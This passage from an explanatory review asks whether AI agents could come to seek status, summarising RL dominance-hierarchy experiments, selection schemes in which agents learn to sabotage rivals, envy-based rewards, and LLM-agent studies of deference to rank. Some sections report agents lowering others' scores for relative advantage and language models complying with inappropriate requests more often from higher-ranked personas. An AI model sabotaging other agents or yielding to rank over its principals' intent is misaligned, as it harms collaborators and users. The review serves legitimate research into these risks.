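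| The same learner without social rewards | Rank paid reliably during training, and the learner came to value it | The motive would fade |
| Conventional software on a neuromorphic chip | Its training or its designers gave the software the motive | It would depend on the software |

An accurate emulation would want status without any social training. The arguments of Pinker, Zador and LeCun don't apply to it, because natural selection shaped the brain it copies. But accuracy is hard to achieve. If part of the motive depends on hormones, as Pinker suggests, a model of the wiring alone might reproduce someone's memories of competing but lose some of the urge to compete. An emulation would also keep the person's learned wants, so an emulated retired judge might still expect deference from programs that don't know who she is.

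Social training would still affect the strength of the motive and the behavior it produced. An emulated person might compete less harshly in a gentler group, as newcomers to the baboon troop in Kenya did.

A brain-like learner with human-like social rewards would have something closer to an innate drive. It would need a way to notice that another agent was reacting to it. In people, according to Byrnes, inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact do this. Programs that only exchange text lack these cues, so their designers would have to supply another. Otherwise, the learner might care what people thought of it but treat other programs as inanimate objects.

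An agent that wants admiration would acquire a status motive only if it also wanted more admiration than others get, or at least couldn't get enough without outranking somebody. Otherwise a group of such agents could all admire one another equally, just as friends can all like one another. Byrnes gives two reasons why people don't. First, admiration feels rewarding when the admirer's reaction seems to matter, and someone who will think well of us whatever we do comes to matter less, so we look for an audience that is harder to please. Second, deference is a convincing sign of admiration because the person who defers gives up something he wanted, and two people can't both defer to each other over the same choice.

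If Byrnes is right, these agents would have a status motive for prestige but perhaps none for dominance.

Without those social rewards, the learner could still come to want rank if rank kept leading to other rewards, as it did for the agent at the feeding place. After three meals there, that agent might give up as much as 0.875 of a meal elsewhere to make the rival step aside, even on the first day without food. This meets the test for a status motive, but the learned want halves with each meeting that brings no food, and after five such meetings the agent would give up less than 0.03 of a meal. If it could also plan, it might see that the food had gone and stop sooner.

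This mechanism differs from the one Russell describes, and LeCun's answer about the delivered coffee only partly addresses it. A planner can drop a means once it achieves the end, but a learner has given the means a value of its own, which lasts until experience corrects it. How long that takes in a large system is unknown, and rank might bring some benefit often enough that the value is never fully corrected.

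The general drive for influence that Cannell proposes could also lead this learner to seek rank, but the learner would have a status motive only if it still valued rank somewhat after rank stopped bringing influence.

The chip makes no difference to conventional software, so any status motive must come from the software's training or its designers. A language model trained on human writing, for instance, could reproduce people's status-seeking on either a neuromorphic chip or an ordinary one.

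### What training among others adds

Not all social training pushes agents towards status. Suppose five agents review one another's code, and each earns 1 point for every good review it receives. Every agent can earn 4 points, so none has to outrank another to do well. If only the agent with the best reviews gets a further 10 points, approval becomes a positional good. The agents want good reviews under both rules, but under the second, one agent can win the bonus only if the others don't.

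An agent trained under the second rule might learn to value coming first, or only to value the bonus. An experimenter could find out which by removing the bonus and having the agent choose between gaining two more points and coming first.

The strength of an agent's training partners also matters. In the example of the two hens, the weaker one did better to walk away from the worm. If the hens were equally strong, each would expect 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 from a fight, so both would have reason to try. An agent that trains only with much stronger or much weaker partners will mostly learn a convention about who gives way. An agent whose partners are of similar strength repeatedly faces contests it might win, so it has more chances to learn that winning is rewarding. Comparing its results with theirs is also more informative, as long as they all have the same tasks.

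Similar strength among agents can also encourage restraint. An agent that needs its partners' help later may lose more by bullying them than it gains. Training that includes shared tasks and lasting relationships might therefore produce agents that compete for a good reputation.

Agents can also pick up status-seeking by imitation. Learners copy many of a successful person's habits, partly because they can't tell which ones produce the success. If an AI learns from recordings of admired surgeons, it may copy how they interrupt junior colleagues as well as how they tie knots, even if nobody rewards it for interrupting.

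It is hard to judge whether such an imitator has a status motive. It might choose 8 coins and first place over 10 coins and second place because the people it learned from did, and so pass the simplest version of the test. But if it is only repeating a familiar choice, it should fail when the experimenter replaces the coins with computing time and first place with an unfamiliar honour. An agent that still gives up resources for rank across many such changes has learned something more general than a response to coins.

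### What selection by relative score favours

Zador and LeCun's argument relies on the fact that AI systems were not produced by natural selection. But designers can impose selection on a population of agents by training them together, copying those that score best and deleting the rest. The effect of this selection depends on how many agents designers compare at once.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't do better and spread. The standard theory assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea to finite ones. He found that an individual using a stable strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors', which he called "spiteful" behaviour. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

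The reason is that selection favours a high relative payoff, not simply a high payoff. Take an act that costs the agent 1 and one rival 3. With N agents, there are N − 1 rivals, so the act lowers their average by 3/(N − 1). The change in the agent's relative payoff is:

−1 + 3/(N − 1)

| Agents in the population | Agent's own payoff | Rivals' average payoff | Agent's relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
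| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

An act that sets the agent back by c and one rival by h improves the agent's relative position only when the number of agents, N, is less than 1 + h/c. If h is three times c, selection favours the act among two agents, is neutral among four, and opposes it among a hundred, because 98 of the 99 rivals then lose nothing while the agent still loses c.

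Selection of this kind can leave every agent with a lower score. For example, if two agents each score 10 when both work, and either can sabotage the other by giving up 1 point to take 3 points off its partner's score, then a saboteur paired with a worker scores 9 and the worker scores 7. If both sabotage, each scores 6. An agent that cared only about its own score would always work, because sabotage lowers that score whatever its partner does. But if designers copy whichever of the two agents did better, they copy the saboteur, and sabotage spreads until both score 6.

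*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) gives the exact condition for two players. An action is stable in Schaffer's sense if, against every other action, it earns at least as much as the opponent does. Sabotage meets this condition, but work doesn't. Some games have no stable action because every action loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A large population doesn't remove the pressure if designers compare agents in small groups. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models a large population in which individuals meet in pairs and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. Spite can evolve in this model, though it can't in standard models, which compare each individual with the population's average. If designers match a hundred agents in pairs and copy the winner of each pair, the harmful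 act gains 2 in every match, just as it does in a population of two.

Rewarding only the very best agent can have a similar effect. Suppose 98 of 100 agents score 10, one scores 12 and the leader scores 12.5. If the second agent gives up 1 point to reduce the leader's score by 3, it comes first with 11 to the leader's 9.5. Its score falls relative to the average, but the designers copy the top scorer regardless of the average.

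Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's idea to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. In their mathematical model, players with the preferences that evolution favours sometimes fight over a resource when players who cared only about their own payoffs would accept a peaceful division. The model doesn't show that real wars start this way, but it suggests that small groups of AI agents selected against one another could learn to refuse reasonable bargains.

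A saboteur bred in this way may pass the test for a status motive by giving up a point to finish ahead in a single game after training, when no one will copy or delete anything. But this could be a narrow habit that it drops in a game with different rules, or it could come more from wanting its rival to do badly than from wanting to be first. An experimenter could check by letting it give up something in exchange for first place without lowering its rival's score.

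The motive could last longer if designers select reward functions instead of finished agents. In the earlier reward R = x − θm, θ sets how much the others' average payoff counts against the agent's own. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games* (2024) describes a similar formula from Morgan and Steiglitz, in which a player subtracts a fraction of its opponent's payoff from its own. They call that fraction the degree of spite.

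In the sabotage game with two agents, the harmful act changes R by −1 + 3θ, so a learner will sabotage its partner if θ is above one third. If designers tried many values of θ and kept those whose learners beat their partners, they would tend to keep values above one third. Every later agent would then have social comparison in its reward function from the start, which would make it an innate drive by the definition used here, even though no designer had decided to include one.

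Selection among reward functions could produce more than rivalry. Byrnes presumes that if designers used an evolution-like search in a simulated world where many AIs of similar power could gain by cooperating, the AIs would develop social instincts of some sort, perhaps unlike ours. He says nobody could know in advance whether these AIs would treat people as members of their group, as outsiders, or as things their social instincts don't apply to.

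## Do reinforcement-learning agents form hierarchies when they train together?

Agents that train together can form a ranking even when their reward functions don't include rank. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) showed this with groups of six agents playing Chicken, also called the Hawk–Dove game. The table shows what an agent scores for playing hawk (insisting) or dove (giving way).

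| | The other plays dove | The other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

### What a settled ranking is worth

Suppose first that the agents can't tell one another apart, so they can't form a ranking. If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, an agent's expected payoff is −2p from playing dove and 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p from playing hawk. While hawk has the higher expected payoff, agents have a reason to play it more often, which raises p until the two payoffs are equal. This happens when 5 − 15p = −2p, so p is 5/13, or about 38%. Each agent's expected payoff is then about −0.77 per game, and in about 15% of games both play hawk and lose 10 each.

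With a settled ranking, the dominant agent scores 5 and the subordinate scores −2. The pair's total rises from −1.54 to 3, but the subordinate does worse than it did without a ranking. It still has no reason to rebel, because playing hawk against the dominant agent's hawk would lower its score from −2 to −10.

Fewer agents lose out in a larger group than this suggests. In a group of six, an agent that dominates k of its five rivals averages (7k − 10)/5 per game. If the six form a strict ranking, their averages from top to bottom are 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2, so only the lowest agent does worse than −0.77.

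Taking turns would produce the same total and split it equally, for an average of 1.5 each per game. But Rachum's agents couldn't take turns, because each agent saw only a number identifying its opponent and had no record of who had gone first last time.

### Three hundred separate populations

Each agent had its own neural network and learned through a standard software library's version of PPO, a widely used algorithm. In every episode, the program paired the six agents at random and each pair played one game. An agent's reward was its score in the game, with no bonus for outscoring other agents. The researchers trained 300 populations, and agents from different populations never met. They counted one agent as dominating another if its rate of playing hawk against that agent was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other agent's rate of playing hawk against it.

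The populations settled into stable hierarchies. Agents at the top played hawk against nearly everyone, and agents at the bottom gave way to nearly everyone. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times.

Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random draws from these would give about 245 different rankings, which is about the variety observed. No agent was stronger than another in this game, so small accidents early in training probably decided each agent's rank.

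Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a loop, like the one in the story about hens. If a coin toss had settled each of the 15 pairs, about 98% of hierarchies would have contained one, so the pairs must have influenced one another. This is likely because each agent uses the same network against every opponent, so learning to insist against one makes it more likely to insist against others, much like the winner effect in animals.

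Rachum and colleagues also compared groups of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice. In both, loops were least common at the very top and bottom of the ranking. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two rankings form in the same way. In early trials with higher learning rates, agents settled at one rank for a while and then moved to another.

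### What keeps the ranking in place

The researchers tested whether the ranking depended on agents recognising one another by sometimes replacing the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from always random to always correct. The more accurately agents identified their opponents, the more one-sided their relations became. Because the researchers changed only the accuracy, this shows that recognition helps to cause the ranking.

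Agents need very little else to form a hierarchy. In the model in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021), agents use arbitrary labels to decide who plays hawk, and none of them has to know the ranking. The modellers wrote the rule for using the labels, whereas Rachum's agents learned theirs through training.

Rachum and colleagues describe the agents as enforcing their hierarchy. If a subordinate plays hawk, the dominant agent usually plays hawk too, and the subordinate scores −10 instead of −2. The dominant agent plays hawk because it has learned that this rival gives way, not because it intends to punish. It loses more from the clash than the rival does, since it scores −10 instead of 5.

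A subordinate that could plan ahead might exploit this. It would lose 8 points with each challenge, but gain 7 points per game once the other agent learned to give way. If that took ten games, the challenger would recover its losses after another 12. These agents learn only from their own recent scores, so they learn to back down after a few clashes. The researchers suggest trying algorithms that take account of how other agents learn, which they think might lead agents to seek dominance deliberately. Such agents would still seek rank for the points it brings.

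The ranking can also outlast the agents that created it. The researchers placed up to four agents from a trained population with untrained ones and checked whether the newcomers ranked themselves as the previous agents in the same numbered positions had. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80% of the old relations among themselves, where chance would give 50%. They presumably learned the ranking from how the experienced agents treated them. A newcomer learns to insist if the experienced agents yield to its number and to give way if they refuse to yield, and it carries this habit into its games with other newcomers.

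### A convention without a status motive

These results show only a convention. A higher rank always brings a higher score in this game, so the game can't test whether an agent would give up points for rank.

An experimenter could create that choice after training by changing the payoff for playing hawk against a dove from 5 to −1. A dominant agent would lose a point each time it played hawk against a rival that played dove, but would lose nothing by playing dove itself. If it were still learning, it would probably keep playing hawk for a while and then stop, like the agent at the feeding place once the food was gone. If the experimenter had switched learning off, it would keep playing hawk indefinitely, but only because its network could no longer change.

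The experiment also used a single learning algorithm, and its agents had no shared task and all belonged to one group. Rachum and colleagues recommended varying all of these. Rachum's own list of papers includes no later work on hierarchies. In *Research update*, Rachum (2025) describes working on a method for explaining what agents do and on essays with David Manheim about how AI might acquire empathy.

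### Rankings that grow out of tasks and inheritance

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) looks for hierarchies in groups that cooperate. It measures how much each agent's action would change if another agent's position or other observed state changed slightly. If robot B steers by robot A's position while A mostly ignores B, A is the leader. A leads the way the front car leads a line of traffic, and gets nothing from B by leading. The study also counts any difference between two agents' scores as a hierarchy. Measured scores almost never tie exactly, so this rule would find a hierarchy in almost any group.

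In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated agents that gather food in threes, breed and die. Each agent is born with a fixed ability of around 100, mostly inherited from its stronger parent and sometimes altered by a random mutation. When three agents cooperate, the program chooses one as speaker, favouring the most able, and more able agents get more of the food.

Mao and Tino then checked whether the links between listeners and speakers formed clear layers. No stable hierarchy formed in any setting when the typical mutation size was 0.1 or less, but stable hierarchies appeared reliably across 20 runs when it was 1 or 2. The amount of variation in the first generation had much less effect.

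The way the program chooses speakers helps explain this. An agent's chance of speaking, relative to another agent's, grows exponentially with its lead in ability. Under one plausible setting, an agent that leads another by 0.1 is about 1.1 times as likely to speak, while one that leads by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. Without fresh mutations, the agents end up with nearly the same ability, so the program picks speakers almost at random.

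None of these agents learns anything about rank or seeks the speaker's role, so the model doesn't include a status motive. Its rules also give leadership and food to more able agents, so a hierarchy based on ability is much less surprising here than a hierarchy among Rachum's equal agents. The more useful result is that a hierarchy can need differences among agents to keep arising in order to last.

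### An inborn reward for aggression

Real animals differ in strength and also learn from their fights. The biologist Olof Leimar included both in a 2021 model. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended that model, simulating 2,000 groups of eight animals over thousands of generations. In each contest, an animal acts aggressively or submits, and it learns from the result through reinforcement. Fights wear animals down and can kill them. Higher-ranked animals have more offspring at the end of the season.

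Most pairs settled their dominance relation in their first contest. Rank followed fighting ability closely, unlike in Chicken, with a correlation between 0.85 and 0.89 in most versions of the model. The correlation was a little lower when only the top animal gained from its rank. Weak animals gave up on contests sooner when they could breed without winning fights and only the top animal gained anything more.

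When Leimar and Bshary removed all the penalties for fighting, no hierarchy formed because the animals never stopped fighting. The same would happen with the Chicken payoffs if a clash between hawks carried no penalty. An agent facing a hawk would then score 0 for insisting and −2 for giving way, so it would never give way.

In the model, offspring arrive only at the end of the season, too late for an animal to learn from them which fights were worth having. Each animal therefore inherits a reward for acting aggressively, and the size of this reward evolves. If its opponent fights back, the animal also receives a penalty, which is larger against a stronger opponent. With an inherited reward of 1, and leaving chance aside, fighting an equal brings 1 − 1 = 0, fighting a somewhat weaker animal brings about 0.39, and fighting a somewhat stronger one brings about −0.65. If the rival submits without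 a fight, the animal receives the full 1.

This inherited reward is an innate drive. An animal with it would risk injury to make others submit even in a group where submission brought no extra offspring. Such an animal passes the test if the experimenter counts injury as the sacrifice and a rival's submission as the rank. But it is driven to act aggressively towards whichever rival it meets, and its reward function does not represent its place in the group. The model shows how evolution could produce such a drive, but not that any real animal has it.

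McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, found that when learners compete in games such as hawk–dove, evolution readily biases how much they value particular actions. In chicken, such a bias could benefit an agent. Suppose its reward function adds 9 points whenever it plays hawk. This raises its reward for a clash with another hawk from −10 to −1, which is better than the −2 for giving way, so the agent never gives way. Its ordinary rivals learn to yield, and it scores 5 points even without counting the bonus.

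The advantage shrinks as the bias spreads, because two biased agents lose 10 each whenever they meet. If ordinary agents keep a settled ranking, and so average 1.5 per game with one another, biased agents outscore them only while fewer than about 30% of the population has the bias. At that share, every agent averages about 0.43, less than a third of what it would score if no agent had the bias. Copying the highest scorers could therefore leave this group worse off, as it did with sabotage.

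### Agents with comparison written into their rewards

Researchers at DeepMind have instead written social comparison into the reward function themselves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted an economic model of fairness. An agent that earns x among N agents receives:

R = x − α × (total lead of richer agents)/(N − 1) − β × (total shortfall of poorer agents)/(N − 1)

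The researchers describe the α term as a simple model of envy and the β term as one of guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05, which makes the penalty for being a coin behind a rival 100 times the penalty for being a coin ahead.

Groups of five agents then played two video games in which they could fine one another. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some nearby, so overpicking can destroy the orchard. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents spend time clearing waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing directly. Ordinary learning agents did badly at both. Envy helped a lot in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because envious agents fined those who took too much. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, if enough agents had it.

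Envy made agents behave much like the saboteurs described earlier. Suppose an envious agent has 10 points and its only rival has 14. The envious agent's reward is 10 − 5 × 4 = −10. If it pays 1 point to fine the rival 3, the gap falls to 2 and its reward rises to 9 − 5 × 2 = −1. A saboteur does the same to any opponent. In Harvest, however, the agent with the most apples is often the one damaging the orchard, so envy protects the orchard.

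In Cleanup, envy penalizes the agents that clean, whose work the group needs. If one agent cleans and picks 2 apples while the other four pick 10 each, its reward with envy is 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. This is probably part of why envy didn't help in that game.

These agents pass the simplest version of the test for a status motive. Suppose an agent can have 10 coins while its only rival has 11, or 8 coins while the rival has 7. The first choice gives a reward of 10 − 5 = 5 and the second gives 8 − 0.05 = 7.95, so the agent gives up two coins to come first. But if the rival had only 10.4 coins in the first case, the reward would be 8 and the agent would stay in second place, so its choice depends on the size of the gap. It also wouldn't give up any coins to move from level to ahead, because being ahead slightly reduces its reward. The agent wants to avoid falling behind, which is only part of wanting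 status.

### Rewards for reputation, influence and shares

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying prestige. Groups of five people played a version of Cleanup. They cooperated when players could identify one another and track each person's contribution, but failed to when players were anonymous. The researchers then built agents that were penalized for having a worse reputation for cleaning than their peers, and for doing much more cleaning than others. Like the people, these agents cooperated only when they could identify one another. Both people and agents cooperated by taking turns cleaning, which the agents in Chicken couldn't do.

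The researchers don't claim that reputation alone explains how people behaved. In the test for a status motive, the agents would give up apples to avoid having a worse reputation than everyone else, but not to become the most admired, because their reward function favours a reputation close to the average.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent earns extra reward for influencing what other agents do. To estimate this influence, the program compares another agent's likely actions with what they would have been if the first agent had acted differently. The reward doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits anyone, so an agent would give up coins for influence that brought it nothing else. Influence is not the same as rank, since two agents can influence each other equally. An agent can also have a lot of influence without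 prestige, for example if all the others run away from it.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead rewards agents for control over their own futures, and treats other agents as a source of interference. This reward is closer to the drive that Cannell thinks explains human status-seeking.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a reward term that gives each agent a preferred split between its own reward and everyone else's. An agent that prefers equal shares has no reason to seek first place. An agent that prefers to get twice what others get would be dissatisfied with equal shares and, if the term had enough weight, would give up some of its own reward to reduce theirs. Changing a single number, the preferred split, can therefore make an agent either fair-minded or status-seeking.

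The table shows what each reward function implies for the test, if its social term carries enough weight and the agent understands its options.

| What the agent's reward includes | Gives up payoff to avoid being behind? | Gives up payoff to be ahead instead of level? |
|---|---|---|
| Its game score only, as in Chicken | No | No |
| Envy and guilt | Yes | No |
| Reputation for contributing | Yes, where reputation is at stake | No |
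| Influence on others | Only if being behind reduces its influence | Only if being ahead adds influence |
| A preferred split of equal shares | Yes | No |
| A preferred split in its own favour | Yes | Yes |

Only the last agent clearly has the motive that people usually mean by wanting status, and its designers would have put it there.

Comparison can also make agents worse at earning rewards. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents that set themselves a target and stay dissatisfied until they reach it. If four agents earn 4, 6, 8 and 10, the one earning 8 is above the average of 7 and has a reason to be content. If it counts only itself and the agent above it, the average is 9 and it is dissatisfied. Agents that compared themselves with all their peers earned less than agents that knew the true range of rewards, and agents that compared themselves only with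 those doing better earned much less. This limits the earlier argument that comparison helps learners find better options, because the rewards of the neighbours an agent ignores are also evidence of what it can earn.

Designers could also let selection decide how much agents care about one another's rewards. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) evolved the social part of the reward function, based on how much reward agents collected, instead of setting it by hand. According to Hughes and colleagues' reputation paper, altruistic motives didn't evolve when an agent's reproductive success depended only on its own rewards, but they could evolve when it also depended on how the rest of its group did.

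## Do language-model agents treat one another by rank?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human writing. It doesn't have hunger, fear of injury or the inborn social circuits that Byrnes proposes, so it is a poor model of the brain's drives. But human writing, including novels, office emails and court transcripts, is full of signs of status, such as who interrupts whom, who apologises and whose advice people take. Experiments on language-model agents (programs that use such a model to decide what to say or do) can therefore test whether a system can learn rank behaviour from culture alone.

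Experiments with language-model agents can't show what a brain-like learner with social rewards would come to want. They also don't cleanly test the influence of culture, because companies train most of these models further to follow instructions. A model that defers to a "team leader" may only be following its prompt. An agent can also respond to rank without seeking it.

### A senior copy and a junior copy

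In a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, enlisted Air Force personnel judged ambiguous black-and-white patterns alongside an unseen partner. Some believed that their partner was an officer. Rank has nothing to do with judging patterns, yet it affected how readily people gave up their own answer for their partner's.

In a master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted this design for pairs of agents. Each agent rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and then gave a final rating. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

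In the main test, both agents ran the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano. The prompts described one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". The senior agent deferred in 24% of trials and the junior agent in 59%. When the prompts described them as equals, the agents deferred about equally often. Barkett then replaced the second agent with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

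| Second agent's model | Label of first agent (always GPT-4.1-nano) | Label of second agent | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Senior | Junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior | Junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior | Senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
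| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The labels failed when the weaker model had the high rank, since both agents then deferred about three times in four. Barkett suggests that the models have an implicit sense of which of them is more capable, and that a label can't override it. The last two rows count against this, because the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one when their labels were equal or absent. A model that sensed its own superiority should have deferred less. The prompts printed in the thesis also don't identify the partner's model, and a single number between 0 and 1 reveals little about it.

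A simpler reading is that the labels had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. It deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whether the prompt called it senior, junior or equal, or gave it no rank. The senior label did affect GPT-4.1-nano, halving its deference to GPT-3.5-turbo.

The higher rates in mixed pairs may come from how Barkett counted deference. Two copies of one model probably often give the same rating, which leaves no disagreement in which to defer. If the copies disagreed on 65 of 100 reviews and the junior agent deferred on 59 of those, it would have deferred in 59% of all reviews but about 90% of disagreements. Two different models probably disagree more often, so they would have more chances to defer, whichever is more capable.

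The strongest evidence about what the label does comes from a pilot whose prompts gave only credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. The two agents' deference differed by 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The 35-point gap appeared only after Barkett rewrote the prompts to assign roles and state whose judgement took precedence. Barkett accepts that the models were probably following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions. If so, the result is weak evidence about prestige, which depends on people deferring to skill without being told to.

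The thesis warns that status-seeking could lead AI systems to deceive, but the agents in its experiment had no way to gain or lose rank. Each pair also met only once, so no ranking could develop as it did among the agents that Rachum and colleagues trained. The models are small and old, and their training text almost certainly included Berger's paper. The thesis also reports its sample size inconsistently, with 50 trials per condition in the methods chapter and about 500 in the results table.

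### Bosses and subordinates in conversation

Longer conversations give rank more chance to affect how agents treat one another. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) paired agents in 14 combinations of roles, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. Each agent received a short character description, such as a teacher who likes creative ways of teaching maths. Human judges agreed that one member outranked the other in 96.5% of the pairs they checked.

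In one test, an agent tried to change its partner's mind, starting from arguments in a collection of persuasive dialogues. In another, the agent asked for something its partner should refuse, such as a dirty joke. The researchers ran each test with the higher-ranked agent starting the conversation and again with the lower-ranked one. GPT-5 then judged whether the partner had been persuaded or had complied.

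| Model | Persuaded by a lower-ranked agent | Persuaded by a higher-ranked agent | Complied with a lower-ranked agent | Complied with a higher-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
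| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The gaps are small but go in the same direction in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-5, a high-ranking requester got about one more unsafe answer in every 45 requests. The persuasion gaps were largest for the three smallest models, so model size explains only part of the effect.

In one condition a teacher answers the principal, and in the other the principal answers the teacher. Because both the asker and the answerer change, the difference in results could come from the asker's authority or the answerer's lower rank. The researchers could separate these effects by having the same teacher answer a principal, another teacher and a pupil.

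Using GPT-5 as the judge is another weakness. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts about 80% of the time. Random errors would tend to shrink a real gap, but GPT-5 is one of the models that seemed to favour authority. If it found arguments more convincing merely because a principal made them, its verdicts could have created some of the gap.

Pronoun use is the clearest sign that models have absorbed how people of different rank speak. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less. GPT-4.1 did the same without being asked. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.66% of its words in the higher role and 2.32% in the lower one, while words such as "we" and "our" made up 3.66% and 2.94%. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern and the Llama models a much weaker one, but Qwen and Phi showed none.

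Low-ranked and high-ranked agents matched their partner's wording about equally, although Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* also reported that lower-ranked agents did so more. The study it covered counted how many of eight types of common word, such as articles and prepositions, an agent used at a rate closer to its partner's usual style than to its own. Low-ranked Llama 3.1 8B agents shifted on 7.1 of the eight on average and high-ranked ones on 6.7, but neither this difference nor those for the other models were statistically significant.

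Role-play is the obvious explanation for most of these results. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, quotes Vijjini as saying, "When we tell a chatbot it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss." None of the agents tried to gain a higher rank. The effect could still be harmful, because companies assign roles in the same way when they deploy an agent as a nurse or a junior analyst.

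The researchers also tried telling the models not to show the effect. Lower-ranked agents then persuaded GPT-5 in 1.6% of their conversations with it, and higher-ranked agents in 1.8%. The gap nearly vanished only because GPT-5 was hardly ever persuaded, which makes the instruction a poor remedy if agents are supposed to learn from one another. Llama 3.1 8B still had a gap of 4.9 points after the same kind of instruction.

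Vijjini and colleagues think the gaps in persuasion and compliance come mainly from the text on which the models first trained. They compared two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained further on people's preferences between answers. The persuasion gap was 3.4 points in the first version and 3.8 in the second, so the preference training didn't produce it. But both versions had been trained to follow instructions. To show that the initial text alone is enough, a model trained only to continue text would have to produce conversations with rank differences.

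### Agents that choose whom to listen to

An agent can also hold high rank by being at the centre of a group's communication. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents form networks while they answered questions together or debated. Each network began with four agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, some agents wrote messages to persuade others to connect with them, and each recipient decided how much of the sender's text to read, how many extra rounds to talk and how much reasoning to do.

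The researchers scored each type of agent by dividing how much communication it sent by how much it received, so a type that sent 60 units and received 40 scored 1.5. When agents differed only in their model, the stronger model usually scored higher. But agents with the role of Explainer generally scored higher than those with the role of Verifier when all of them ran the same Gemini model, and even when the Explainers ran a weaker model than the Verifiers. In debates, agents arguing for a claim scored higher than those arguing against it.

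Part of this advantage comes from the program's design, which picks senders from a type more often if that type has already sent more. Suppose there are ten Explainers and ten Verifiers, the Explainers have sent 60 of the 100 units so far, and each agent adds a baseline weight of 1. The chance that the next sender is an Explainer is (60 + 10) / (100 + 20), or about 58%, although Explainers are only half the group. This feedback enlarges any lead, but it doesn't explain why the same roles kept getting ahead. The roles themselves are probably the reason, since an Explainer's job is to tell others things and a Verifier's is to check what others say, so one would expect Explainers to send more.

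An agent could become central without wanting to. The prompts asked senders to be persuasive, senders faced no penalty for sending messages, and the recipients and the program determined the rest of the outcome. Running the same protocol with every agent equally likely to be a sender would show how much of the ranking comes from the agents' own choices.

The ranking still affected answer quality. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and ran five more rounds of messages on each of 50 questions. Both false claims and correct evidence spread to more agents when they started with a central agent. When the researchers weakened the messages from Explainers to Verifiers, accuracy rose modestly in networks where the central agents were less reliable than the others and fell gradually in networks where they were more reliable.

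Larger groups of agents also end up with very unequal shares of attention. On Chirper.ai, a social media site where all the accounts are language-model agents, a few accounts attract a very large share of the followers, as on human sites, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026). However, people write each agent's description, and the site then runs the agent. An agent described as a celebrity will write like one whether or not it wants status. The study's data end in April 2024, so the models were early ones.

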